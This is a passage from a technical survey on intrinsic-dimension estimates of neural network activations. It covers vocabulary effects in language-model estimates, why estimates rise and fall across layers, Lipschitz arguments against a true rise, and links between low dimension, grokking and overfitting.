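The data set with 100 nouns falls inside the switch at this k. For data sets inside the switch, the estimates started near the low ones in the early layers and joined the high ones by the last layers. The low early estimates are expected if the 64th neighbour lies inside a tight cluster and the 128th lies outside it, because the ratio of their distances is then large, and GRIDE gives a low dimension for a large ratio.

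If the switch depends only on counting neighbours, the ratio k/m should determine where it happens. Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates for all six values of k against k/m. The curves nearly coincided and rose where the formula, which has no parameters to fit, predicts. The match held in layers 5, 21 and 30 and was somewhat noisier in layer 36, the last.

Osman and colleagues also checked directly whether neighbours share a word. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of the m − 1 nearest neighbours of a sample ended in the same noun. In the last layers of the data sets with many nouns, the share fell to between 20% and 40%, still far above the 0.1% or less expected by chance with at least 1,000 nouns. The clusters loosen towards the output, so the counting rule is less exact there. This loosening also produces a sharp second peak in the late layers of the data sets near the switch.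 They regard that peak as an artefact, whereas the broader peak in the middle layers appears in both regimes.

They are less certain why the order of the estimates differs between the regimes. For the local regime, they suggest that more samples per noun reveal more of the directions in which its activation can vary. Edge errors would have the same effect. With one noun, the 128 nearest neighbours make up about 1% of its samples, but with 50 nouns they make up 64% of each noun's 200 samples, so the neighbourhood reaches the edge of the noun's cluster and the estimate falls. For the global regime, they suggest that more nouns occupy more independent directions. With 2,500 nouns, at least 99.4% of the neighbours at k = 512 already belong to other nouns, and with 5,000 at least 99.8% do, so the estimates level off.

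The switch also occurred at the predicted point in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It occurred with the MLE instead of GRIDE, and with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names instead of nouns alone. All the text came from English Wikipedia, so the evidence does not cover other languages or genres. The counting argument would apply wherever activations of the same word cluster together.

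The rule helps to interpret other studies. If every prompt in a set of exam questions ends with "Answer:", the prompts all share the same final token, and the set is in the local regime at every usable k. Domenichelli and colleagues cut their excerpts at the end of a sentence, so most end in a full stop, and their scores mainly reflect how the full stop's activation varies with the preceding text. Cheng and colleagues' shuffled text has a lower dimension than the original, but both have the same word frequencies, so the variety of final words does not explain the difference.

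The average in *Less is More* probably mixes two regimes, neighbourhoods that contain a single word and neighbourhoods that span different words. About one word in twenty in English text is "the", so a sample of 60,000 tokens would contain about 3,000 of them, and all 128 neighbours of a "the" can be other instances of it. A word that occurs ten times in the sample can have at most nine neighbours that are the same word. Fine-tuning on a different corpus or changing N could alter this mixture even if the clusters keep the same shape.

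### Nouns and prepositions

Osman and colleagues use nouns and prepositions as an example of a misleading comparison. In Qwen3-8B, with k = 128, they compared 10,000 samples ending in a noun with 10,000 ending in a preposition. The nouns had a substantially higher dimension in nearly every layer, which could suggest that their greater variety of meanings requires a richer representation.

But the noun samples ended in more than 2,600 different words, with about four samples per word on average, while the preposition samples ended in only about 43, with about 230 samples each. The switch at this k begins at 78 different words. The comparison was therefore between how the activations of individual prepositions vary with context and how the activations of the whole noun vocabulary are spread out.

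With 25 words from each class and 400 samples per word, both classes were in the local regime and the result reversed, with prepositions having the higher dimension across the layers. A plausible reason is that the meaning of "of" or "in" depends heavily on the words around it. The matched comparison shows that the original difference depended on the vocabulary of the samples. It covers only 25 words per class at one scale, so it does not show that prepositions are more complex than nouns in general.

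Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, compared word classes within single documents, using four language models and 539 documents of about 1,200 words each. Each word's neighbours could belong to any class, so all the classes shared one reference set, but the estimate for each class pooled only the results for its own words. The dimension of function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, peaked earlier in the network and fell sooner than that of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The differences between classes narrowed in the last layers.

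A classifier given only each word's estimated dimension in every layer distinguished function words from other words with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% after shuffling the estimates. The two classes therefore do differ in estimated dimension in these clouds, but repetition may contribute to the difference. In a 1,200-word document, "the" can occur 60 times while most nouns occur once or twice, so function words have many more neighbours that are the same word. Placing both classes in one cloud does not remove this imbalance. Osman and colleagues matched the number of occurrences, but Vallisa and colleagues did not.

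### What a study has to report

A dimension estimate for a language model needs enough detail for someone else to rebuild the cloud and the neighbourhoods:

- the model and layer, and whether the activations come before or after the final normalisation
- the source and length of the texts, which tokens supply the points, and how the study handles duplicates
- the number of points, and any separate reference set
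- the number of different words among the points, and how often each occurs
- the distance and any rescaling of the activations
- the estimator, the neighbourhood size, and the method of averaging

The neighbourhood size needs care because researchers define k differently. Cheng and colleagues, unlike Osman and colleagues, use k for the nearer of GRIDE's two neighbours, so k = 128 in their notation would compare the 128th and 256th neighbours. They also choose k separately for each model, corpus and layer by looking for a plateau in a plot, so readers need the chosen values to compare layers.

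Some checks take little enough computation to run with every estimate. Osman and colleagues recommend measuring the share of neighbours that are the same word and comparing the number of different words with N/k. Quemy recommends repeating the estimate after removing the shortest 10% of the vectors or rescaling them all, since a large change means that a few short vectors dominate the result. If a study uses a reference set, repeating the estimate with a second random set of the same size shows whether the ranking of the texts depends on the choice of references.

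## Why estimates rise and fall across layers

Even with the same inputs, estimator and neighbourhood size, the estimated dimension changes between layers of a network. It usually rises in the early or middle layers and then falls towards the output. Many researchers take this as evidence that a network first enriches its representation and then compresses it. Schulte and Rügamer object that a layer cannot raise the true dimension of its input, so a rising estimate must reflect something else.

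### The hump in image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues found this rise and fall in 14 image classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, all trained on ImageNet. For each of the seven largest ImageNet categories, they passed 500 images through a network and estimated the dimension at each layer with TwoNN, then averaged the seven results. The VGG and ResNet averages rose almost together to a peak between 100 and 120, at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4 (0 is the input and 1 is the output), and then fell to roughly 10 at the output. AlexNet's rise was smaller.

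The hump in the curve of estimates across layers develops during training. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the curve was nearly flat, which Ansuini and colleagues explain by the fact that random layers roughly preserve distances and therefore the estimate. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* reports that the curve for an untrained ResNet152 instead falls through the layers. The hump was present after 8 to 13 passes through the training data. GRIDE returned lower values at larger neighbourhood sizes, with the largest drops where the estimates were high, so the height of the peak depends on the scale at which it is measured.

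Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the estimate starts low because images vary greatly in properties irrelevant to the label, such as brightness, and this variation stretches the input data along a few directions. Suppose 10,000 points evenly fill a strip 100,000 units long and one unit wide. Neighbours lie about 10 units apart along the strip, so the width hardly affects their distances and TwoNN returns about 1. If a layer shrinks the strip's length by a factor of 100,000, the strip becomes a unit square and the estimate rises to about 2.

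One test of this explanation used the MNIST digits and a small network whose estimates did not rise in the early layers. Adding a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels, lowered the estimate for the input from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the brightened digits still reached about 98% accuracy, but its estimates now rose and then fell across the layers. The experiment shows that stretched inputs can produce the rise, but not that they cause it in the ImageNet networks.

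*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same account of stretched data but treats the rise as an error from having only finitely many points. In its own networks, trained on synthetic data, the estimates fell from each layer to the next. Recordings from four areas of rat visual cortex offer a loose parallel. In *Prune and distill* (2022), the TwoNN estimate for these recordings rises from the first area to the third and falls in the fourth, but four areas are too few to establish a shape.

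The position and height of the peak vary with the data. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six convolutional networks on two-class problems from eleven image collections and used the MLE with 20 neighbours. The table gives averages over the six networks for some of the collections.

| Images | Peak estimate | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39 | 0.40 |
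| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.65 |
| SVHN | 26 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | 14 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays | 34 | 0.40 |
| Knee X-rays | 26 | 0.65 |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0.23 |
| Prostate MRI | 6 | 0.05 |

The average relative depth of the peak was 0.57 for the four natural collections and 0.35 for the seven medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that the medical peaks come earlier because diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which a network can form in earlier layers. But the peaks for ImageNet and chest X-rays came at the same relative depth, so the difference in averages depends on a few collections. The height of the peak was more regular, at about double the estimate for the raw images, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two across the collections.

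Their ImageNet peak of 39 is also far below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found with a different estimator, different sampling and networks trained on all the categories. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, compared estimators on the same four pretrained networks. Estimates from TwoNN, the MLE and a new estimator calibrated on simulated points all rose and then fell across the layers. But two versions of the new estimator, which treat the average angle between neighbours differently, gave peak estimates 100 to 214 dimensions apart. The rise and fall is therefore much better established than the height of the peak.

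### The abstraction phase in language models

Cheng and colleagues found a similar hump in the last-token activations of their five language models. The peak lies between about layer 7 and layer 20 of 32 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, OPT-6.7B. All five also have a second, usually smaller peak near the output. The main peak is absent in untrained models and much lower on shuffled text. In Pythia, which was released in versions from many stages of training, the estimates grew and became more peaked as training went on.

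To find out what happens at the peak, Cheng and colleagues compared the neighbours of each sequence in different layers. For every sequence, they found its nearest neighbour in layer A, then that neighbour's rank by distance in layer B. The average rank, scaled to run from about 0 to about 1, is the information imbalance. A value near 0 means that nearest neighbours in A are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that they are, on average, no closer in B than randomly chosen sequences.

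The imbalance from each layer to the first layer was highest around the peak, so sequences that are neighbours there are not neighbours at the input. Between different models, the imbalance was low where their peaks overlapped. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, which had the highest estimates, predicted neighbours in the other models better than the reverse. The imbalance between models was also low in places outside the peaks, so two models can agree without a high estimate.

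Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the activations of each layer. Accuracy at recovering sentence length began to fall around the start of the peak in intrinsic dimension. Accuracy at recognising swapped words, a word that does not fit, or two clauses in an implausible order was at or near its highest within the peak. The same was true of judging whether a film review is positive and whether a comment is toxic. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak marks an abstraction phase, in which a model shifts from representing the surface features of a text to representing its syntax and meaning.

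For four of the models, this is weak evidence for a link with dimension. Their peak covers more than a third of the layers, so any ability that develops in the middle of a network is likely to level off inside it. OPT is a better test because its peak comes late, and its classifiers for syntax and meaning also level off late. But one unusual model is not enough to separate the effect of dimension from the effects of everything else that develops in the same layers. Cheng and colleagues leave experiments that constrain the dimension directly to future work.

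An earlier peak also went with lower surprisal, which means better next-token prediction (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). So did a higher peak, although less clearly (−0.46, p = 0.09). Each correlation uses 15 points, from five models on three text collections. Points from the same model are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

Cheng and colleagues note that earlier work by Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues, mostly on image and protein models, found the meaningful information in the low-dimensional layers after the first peak instead. That work averaged activations over the tokens of each sequence and classified the averages by their nearest neighbours, which may account for part of the difference.

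### Later reports and exceptions

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with other point clouds. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, used the activations of every token, about 1,800 per layer, in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimates peaked at values between 19 and 22 in all six models, although the activations had from 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also describes a rise in the shallow layers, a peak in the middle-to-deep layers and a gradual decline. This pattern is visible early in training and holds across model sizes.

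Joshi and colleagues show that the curve depends on where in a layer the activations come from. All these language models are transformers, which keep a running activation for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds two updates to it, first one from an attention step that brings in information from other tokens, then one from a small network called the MLP that processes each token separately. In 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, the curve for the MLP updates had a clear hump, while the curve for the residual stream changed more smoothly and often in one direction.

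Cheng and colleagues also measured the residual stream and found a clear hump, so the difference probably comes from the texts. Multiple-choice prompts built from one template end in the same token, so the vocabulary effect Osman and colleagues discovered could change the curve. The curve's shape also depended on the type of question, with a sharp hump on questions about cause and effect and a flatter one on science questions. On arithmetic, the residual-stream curve of the larger Pythia models had a low point instead of a hump, and accuracy began to rise after it. Joshi and colleagues describe the link between the peak and a model's decisions as correlational.

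### Why a layer cannot raise the true dimension

Schulte and Rügamer's objection has four premises:

1. The MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE all target the pointwise dimension, which they approach as the data grow and the neighbourhoods shrink.
2. The layers of a neural network are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor.
3. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension.
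4. The estimates rise in the early layers.

They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even allowing for a consistent bias. The true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so if the estimate were the same increasing function of it at every layer, the estimate could not rise either.

The third premise has a short proof. Suppose a layer f stretches distances by at most a factor L. Every activation within distance ρ of x then lands within distance Lρ of f(x). If μ is the distribution of activations before the layer and ν the distribution after it, the ball around f(x) holds at least as much probability as the ball around x:

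ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)).

If the right-hand side equals c · ρ^d for small ρ, writing r for Lρ gives

ν(B(f(x), r)) ≥ (c/L^d) · r^d.

The stretching factor changes only the constant, so the probability within radius r of f(x) shrinks no faster than r^d. In a cloud of more than d dimensions it would shrink faster, so the dimension after the layer is at most d. For example, halving a small radius leaves half of the probability on a line but a quarter on a plane. A Lipschitz map of the line cannot leave only a quarter at every halving, so it cannot produce a plane. The dimension can fall, however, because a layer that sends every input to the same point produces a cloud of dimension 0.

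The limit on stretching is essential, because a continuous function can raise dimension. A space-filling curve sends a line onto a whole square, which it can do only by stretching tiny distances by ever larger factors. Brown and colleagues' 2022 argument, that dimension cannot rise because each layer is a function of the previous layer's activations, is therefore incomplete. Schulte and Rügamer also prove a general version of their result. If a map turns a distance t into at most L · t^α, with α between 0 and 1, the dimension can grow by a factor of at most 1/α. For the standard space-filling curves α is 1/2, so the dimension can at most double, as it does from line to square.

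The conflict with the estimates appears even in a single step. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the distance between two points. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) nevertheless reports that ReLU steps raised the estimated dimension by a factor of about 1.16 in networks trained on small images. Mixing separate manifolds does not explain such rises either. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension separately for each of the seven ImageNet categories in ResNet-34, every estimate rose in the early layers.

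### Attention and the last token

Convolutions, ReLU, pooling and the usual forms of normalisation are all Lipschitz, so the second premise holds for ordinary image classifiers. Standard attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, because it weights tokens by products of their activations, and products become steeper as the activations grow. Similarly, the slope of x² is 2x, which has no limit on the whole line but has size at most 2M when x stays between −M and M. Schulte and Rügamer therefore restrict the result for attention to bounded inputs. This restriction matters little, since the proof uses only small balls around each point and so needs a limit on stretching only near that point.

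Some models also contain discontinuous steps. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so a tiny change in the activation can switch the token to different ones. This can split a cloud of activations into pieces, but it cannot raise the dimension within a piece. The conclusion therefore still holds unless a nonzero fraction of activations lies exactly on a switching boundary.

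The more serious gap is that the proof compares a cloud with its own image under a layer, but a language model's last-token cloud is not the image of the previous layer's last-token cloud. The last token's activation also depends on the earlier tokens' activations in the previous layer. Suppose the first token's activation varies along a line while the last token's is constant, so the last-token cloud has dimension 0. After one attention step, the last token's activation can depend on the first token's, and the dimension can rise to 1 even though the step is Lipschitz.

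A real rise in dimension happens in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and add a class token that collects information for the final classification. The class token starts with the same activation for every image, so its activations initially form a single point, which has dimension 0. If its activation in later layers varies across a continuous range of images, the dimension has truly risen. Schulte and Rügamer use the class token in their analysis of three vision transformers, so their proof does not rule out a true rise between those layers.

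The proof does apply to a larger cloud, in which each point lists all the tokens' activations for one input. That cloud's dimension cannot rise from layer to layer, and it is an upper limit on the dimension of the last-token cloud in the same layer. The proof does not imply that the last-token dimension falls from layer to layer. The same is true of the dimension of the MLP updates that Joshi and colleagues measured, because each update depends on the residual stream, not on the previous update alone.

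### Dimension zero for text

Schulte and Rügamer prove that every layer of a language model has dimension zero. The proof requires only that all possible prompts can be listed, so it also covers attention, jumps and clouds of last-token activations. Any rise in the estimates across layers must therefore reflect something other than a rise in dimension.

Digital images raise a difficulty, because there are also only finitely many pictures with 150,528 whole-number colour values between 0 and 255. Schulte and Rügamer reply that the light a camera records varies continuously and that rounding it to whole numbers is a technical approximation. There is no such continuum between two words. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on which idealisation we choose as well as on counting.

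The dimension of zero also applies to a scale that no sample reaches. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a study uses about 10,000 of them. The proof does not determine whether the cloud spreads out in many directions or few at the distances between those 10,000 activations. Other parts of the discrete structure are visible at this scale, such as the clusters of activations that share a final word.

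### Limits and finite scales

The Lipschitz argument has the same limitation, since it concerns the limit of zero radius while every estimate uses a finite radius. In the shrinking strip example, the true dimension is 2 before and after the layer, and the layer only shortens distances, yet the estimate rises from 1 to 2. It rises because the strip's second direction was already present in the input but was too narrow there for 10,000 points to detect.

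Folding can also raise the estimate. For example, a Lipschitz map can turn a circle into the curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, ..., cos 500θ, sin 500θ, stretching short steps about 6,500 times. The circle and the curve both have dimension 1. With 100 random points, neighbouring angles are typically about 0.06 radians apart, while the fastest wave repeats every 0.013 radians. Nearly every pair of points on the curve is then about 31.6 apart, so TwoNN returns a value far above 1. With a million points, the curve is nearly straight between neighbours, and the estimate is about 1 again.

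Both examples satisfy all of Schulte and Rügamer's premises, and in both the estimate is a fair description of the cloud at the sampled distances. Their argument therefore refutes a claim about the true dimension but leaves open whether dimension at a fixed scale is informative. It also does not show which of the two mechanisms operates in a given network. Much more data could in principle distinguish them, because the estimate would rise to 2 for the unstretched strip and fall to 1 for the folded curve. In a cloud of 100 dimensions, however, even a million times as much data shortens the distances between neighbours by only about 13%.

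The objection defeats some published interpretations. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that the peak is about double the estimate for the raw images because a network does not find the smallest possible description of its data. That cannot explain a doubling of the true dimension, since the layers of a convolutional network cannot produce a cloud with more dimensions than its input. Mabrok interprets the hump as a real change in the dimension of a smooth manifold that contains all of a layer's activations. For prompts up to any fixed length, these activations form a finite set, and a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. The dimension therefore depends on which manifold we choose, unless we also specify a scale.

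Brown and colleagues had already replied to this objection. They attributed the rising estimates to errors in TwoNN but pointed out that a layer can change the distances between neighbours without changing the true dimension. They considered the estimate a valid measure of complexity as long as trends and comparisons are consistent. Schulte and Rügamer show that, across the layers of a convolutional network, the estimates are not consistent with the true dimension. Whether the estimate, which is calculated from neighbour distances, measures complexity therefore depends on what it predicts. Huang and colleagues accept the Lipschitz result and use their curves only to compare the geometry of representations.

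### What the estimates do follow

Schulte and Rügamer found that in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the distances from each last-token activation to its neighbours grow through the network. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grow by about the same amount as those to the 32nd and 64th. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate. For example, if the two nearest neighbours of a typical point move from distances of 10 and 12 to 20 and 22, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1 and TwoNN's estimate rises from 3.8 to 7.3. In later layers, the distances to the farther neighbours grow slightly faster, and the estimates fall.

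This restates a high estimate as a ratio near 1, but does not explain why the distances grow together. Schulte and Rügamer point to the length of the activation vectors, which also grows through the hidden layers and closely follows the neighbour distances. Length alone cannot be the cause, because the estimators ignore overall scale. In convolutional networks, the lengths mostly shrink from layer to layer, yet the estimates still rise and then fall.

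A more plausible cause is that the layers add new directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that as a language model takes in more of each prompt's context, it moves the last activations of different prompts into different regions. Suppose a layer adds a component perpendicular to all the existing ones, and any two prompts are 20 apart in it. By Pythagoras, distances of 10 and 12 become 22.4 and 23.3, and the estimate rises from 3.8 to about 16.

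Two other possible explanations are the number of coordinates and the average cosine similarity between activations. The number of coordinates cannot explain the curve in the language models, because every layer has 4,096. In VGG-16, the estimate keeps rising after the number of coordinates has begun to shrink. The average cosine similarity hardly changes through the hidden layers, staying near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. This is weaker evidence against cosine similarity as an explanation, since the average covers all pairs of prompts and the estimators use only the closest ones.

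The best match they found is the von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. To calculate it, they subtract the mean activation and find the share p_i of the total variance along each principal direction. The entropy is

S = −Σ p_i log p_i.

S is log 10, or about 2.3, if ten directions have equal shares of the variance, and 0 if one direction has all of it. In the three language models, the entropy rises strongly in the early layers and falls in the later ones, much like the GRIDE estimates. Schulte and Rügamer found the same resemblance in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They propose that the hump reflects variance spreading over more linear directions and then concentrating again.

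This account avoids the contradiction because a Lipschitz map can raise the entropy. Mapping the circle to the folded curve, for example, raises S from log 2 (0.7) to log 1,000 (6.9). As we sample more points from the curve, its entropy stays at 6.9 while TwoNN's estimate falls to 1. Entropy describes the whole cloud and the estimators describe neighbourhoods, so they should agree best when the points are sparse.

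Other measurements of linear spread disagree about the middle layers. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) applies PCA to the MLPs of 58 language models, and in 76% of them the middle third of the layers uses a larger share of its available directions than the outer thirds do. A Qwen2.5-3B with random weights does not show this pattern. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for the participation ratio and the effective rank, which are both closely related to the entropy. In all eight of its models, both measures are low in the middle layers and rise towards the output. The two studies use different texts and may also prepare the activations differently, which matters because a large component shared by all activations lowers such measures unless the researcher subtracts the mean.

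The evidence linking intrinsic dimension to entropy is that their curves look similar. It doesn't include an experiment that changes one and measures the other. An older result also counts against a simple version of the link. Ansuini and colleagues found that the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance followed much the same curve in trained and untrained VGG-16 networks, whereas the TwoNN estimate had a hump only after training. Schulte and Rügamer compared entropy and dimension only in pretrained networks. A stronger test would measure entropy in untrained networks, where the hump in the dimension estimates disappears, and on shuffled text, where it shrinks.

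## Low dimension as a sign that a network has learned a simple solution

If estimated dimension measures complexity, it should predict something that depends on complexity. The usual candidate is generalisation, a network's performance on data it did not see in training. Several groups have found that networks with lower-dimensional activations generalise better, although not in every comparison.

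### The argument from simplicity

Brown and colleagues, who introduced LLID, start from Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest of several plausible explanations. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, including by memorising each example, noise included. If two networks fit the training data equally well, the one that relies on fewer patterns has probably memorised less noise, so it should do better on new data. Brown and colleagues also assume that the dimension of the activations measures simplicity. They call a network simple if its LLID is low, and plausible if its training accuracy and peak intrinsic dimension are high enough.

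There is some theoretical support for this. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) derives an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. With n training examples and activations of dimension d, the main term of the limit shrinks roughly as

n^(−1/d).

The term measures how closely a sample of activations resembles the distribution it came from. With 50,000 examples, it is 0.11 if d is 5 and 0.58 if d is 20. When d is high, it shrinks very slowly with more data, as does the distance between neighbours.

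The limit also depends on how strongly the later layers amplify small changes in the activations. If the activations lie along a line but the network's output switches between two classes every 0.001 units, the dimension is 1 and the network can still generalise badly. Another term accounts for label information that the layer has lost. A layer that sends every input to the same point has dimension 0 and almost no generalisation gap, because the network performs equally badly on training data and new data. The theory also concerns the true dimension, not an estimate at a finite scale.

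### Three meanings of complexity

A representation can be complex because it varies in many independent directions, because it takes a long description to specify, or because a later layer has to combine many neurons to extract the information the task requires. Intrinsic dimension measures only the number of independent directions.

A set's dimension does not determine how long its description must be. A curve through 1,000 random points has dimension 1, but describing it requires listing the points. A solid ball in 100 dimensions has dimension 100, but a centre and a radius describe it completely. A classifier that memorises arbitrary labels for 10,000 pictures could map each picture to one of ten points, one for each label. Its activations for those pictures would have dimension 0, although its rule for sorting them would amount to a list of 10,000 entries.

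Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, measure how many neurons one has to observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. They use partial information decomposition, which splits a layer's information about the label into parts according to which neurons provide it. Some parts are available from any of several neurons. Others require a group, as when one neuron holds an encrypted message and another holds the key. Their measure is

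C = (1/I) · Σ Π_i m_i,

where I is the total information about the label, Π_i is one part of it, and m_i is the smallest number of neurons that provide that part.

If each of four labels has its own neuron, C is 1. If four on-off neurons encode 16 labels as binary numbers, C is 1.67, which is below 4 because a single neuron already gives some information about the label, such as whether its number is odd. If two neurons have eight activation levels each and the label depends on whether exactly one of them is above its threshold, neither neuron is informative alone, and C is 1.89.

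This last example shows how C differs from intrinsic dimension. If the label depended only on the first neuron, a later layer could ignore the second, but the activations would still be exactly the same points. Their dimension would also be the same, since the estimators don't use the labels.

Ehrlich and colleagues compared the two measures in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They analysed three successive layers of five neurons, with each neuron restricted to eight activation levels, in 20 training runs. C fell during training and from each of these layers to the next. They estimated local intrinsic dimension with a form of local PCA. Its average rose at first and then fell during training, but it did not fall consistently from layer to layer. In their view, the measures differ because C concerns only information about the label.

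The comparison is small. A layer with five neurons has at most five dimensions, so the estimates had little room to differ. Another information-based measure also did not fall from layer to layer, so the consistent order could be a feature of C rather than of the network. The full calculation is infeasible for larger layers, because five neurons give 7,579 parts and six give more than 7.8 million.

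They also trained the network on digits with randomly assigned labels, which it could only memorise. C peaked as training accuracy rose. It then declined on the training images but stayed substantially higher on the test images. A memorising network can therefore develop a fairly simple code for the examples it has memorised. Whether a simplicity measure reveals memorisation may depend on whether the activations come from training data or new data.

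### Regularised image classifiers

Brown and colleagues tested the simplicity argument on ResNet-18 networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. They used two regularisation methods, which discourage overfitting, and tried 25 strengths of weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and 16 of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, as the argument requires.

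With both methods, stronger regularisation lowered LLID. Networks with a lower LLID had higher validation accuracy, as did networks with a higher peak intrinsic dimension, which always occurred after the first block of layers. Brown and colleagues therefore used the ratio of peak to last-layer dimension, and found that networks with higher ratios were more accurate. They interpret this to mean that a good classifier extracts varied features early and reduces them to a simple representation before the final decision.

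The ratio is more reliable as a description of distances between neighbours than as a comparison of numbers of directions, because the layers of a convolutional network cannot raise the true dimension of their input. It may still be a useful predictor, but Brown and colleagues report it only for ResNet-18.

Very strong regularisation produced the clearest exception to the simplicity argument. Soon after the regularisation strength passed its best value, peak dimension and validation accuracy both dropped quickly, especially on CIFAR-100. LLID kept falling while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect, so the networks with lower LLID generalised worse even though they fitted the training data about equally well. Brown and colleagues suggest that strong regularisation prevents the early layers from learning features varied enough to distinguish 100 classes. A low LLID is therefore a good sign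 only up to a point, and the peak dimension helps to show when a network has passed it.

### Grokking

A difference in accuracy between differently regularised networks has many possible explanations. In grokking, a single network first fits the training data perfectly and much later, often suddenly, becomes accurate on unseen data. This allows a comparison within one network, whose size, training data and training accuracy are the same before and after the change.

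Brown and colleagues trained 16 two-layer transformers to divide numbers modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 · 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They varied the weight decay and the share of all possible problems used for training. When a network grokked, its LLID dropped at about the same time as its validation accuracy rose. The lowest LLID each network reached averaged 8.53 for those that grokked and 16.16 for those that had not grokked after 40,000 steps. In some runs with little training data, LLID first jumped as grokking began and then fell below its earlier level.

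These averages do not show whether LLID separates every network that grokked from every network that did not. Weight decay may also account for part of the difference, because increasing it makes grokking happen earlier and, in image classifiers, lowers LLID.

*Less is More* reports a similar drop measured only on training examples. Its small transformers were trained on 10% to 50% of all addition problems modulo 197, with five runs for each share. All the networks soon reached nearly perfect training accuracy, so this accuracy did not indicate which of them would generalise. The mean local dimension, estimated with a localised version of TwoNN, rose in all the networks during the first few thousand steps. It then fell significantly in those that grokked, but stayed mostly flat in those trained on 10% or 15% of the problems, whose validation accuracy never rose far.

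The drop in dimension began at about the same time as the rise in validation accuracy. It is therefore a sign that generalisation has started, although *Less is More* describes it as predicting grokking. It could still be useful where labelled validation data are scarce, because measuring it requires no labels.

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three moduli, 113, 149 and 197, and five runs for each training share. It applied the same localised TwoNN to 2,000 activations, but took them from test problems. With the modulus 197, the mean local dimension rose to between 20 and 25 while the network memorised the training data, then fell to about 5 when it grokked. Grokking came at around step 15,000 to 20,000 with 30% of the problems for training and at around step 35,000 to 45,000 with 20%, and the drop in dimension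 shifted with it. The other two moduli showed the same pattern.

In all three studies, the dimension is high during memorisation and falls sharply around the time the network generalises. Together they cover two arithmetic operations, four moduli, and both training and unseen problems. However, they measured dimension only in small transformers, and modular arithmetic may be unusually favourable to the claim. Its numbers form a cycle, so a network can represent them as angles on a few circles. Memorising separate answers for thousands of pairs does not need that structure. A task without such a compact rule might not produce the same drop.

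As a control, Tang and colleagues also shuffled varying shares of the training labels, so that some of the data contradicted the arithmetic rule. Transformers still grokked with up to 10% of the labels shuffled, but with 20% or more they did not grok within 60,000 steps. Tang and colleagues tracked these networks with persistent homology, a method that detects loops in a point cloud and measures the range of distances over which each loop persists. The persistence of the most prominent loop in the token embeddings had a rank correlation with test accuracy of 0.69 at 10% shuffling and 0.08 at 20%.

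This links the loops to generalisation, since training alone did not produce them. But Tang and colleagues report the control only for persistent homology, not for local dimension. The closest equivalent for dimension is the flat curve in the networks that *Less is More* trained on 10% or 15% of the problems. Those networks had correct labels but too few examples, so they do not show how the dimension behaves when the data contain no rule to learn.

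In the control runs, test accuracy in the transformers that grokked changed about 1,000 steps before persistent homology did. In simpler networks without attention, the two changed at about the same time. If local dimension behaves in the same way, its drop results from or accompanies generalisation and is not an early stage of it.

### Overfitting and fine-tuning

*Less is More* also tracked the mean local dimension while pretrained language models learned practical tasks. In one experiment, a BERT model learned to classify remarks from dialogues into seven emotions. Its mean local dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 after the first pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 over the later passes. The validation loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to wrong answers, also rose strongly after the first pass. The rise in dimension therefore coincided with overfitting,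 and this rise was visible in the training data alone.

Stopping at the lowest dimension would not have given the best classifier on every score. A score that counts all emotions equally kept improving until about the third pass, while one that gives common emotions more weight fell after the second. The model was probably getting better at rare emotions and worse at common ones. The overfitted model's dimension was still nearly 2 below the original model's, so the sign of overfitting was a rise in dimension, not a high value.

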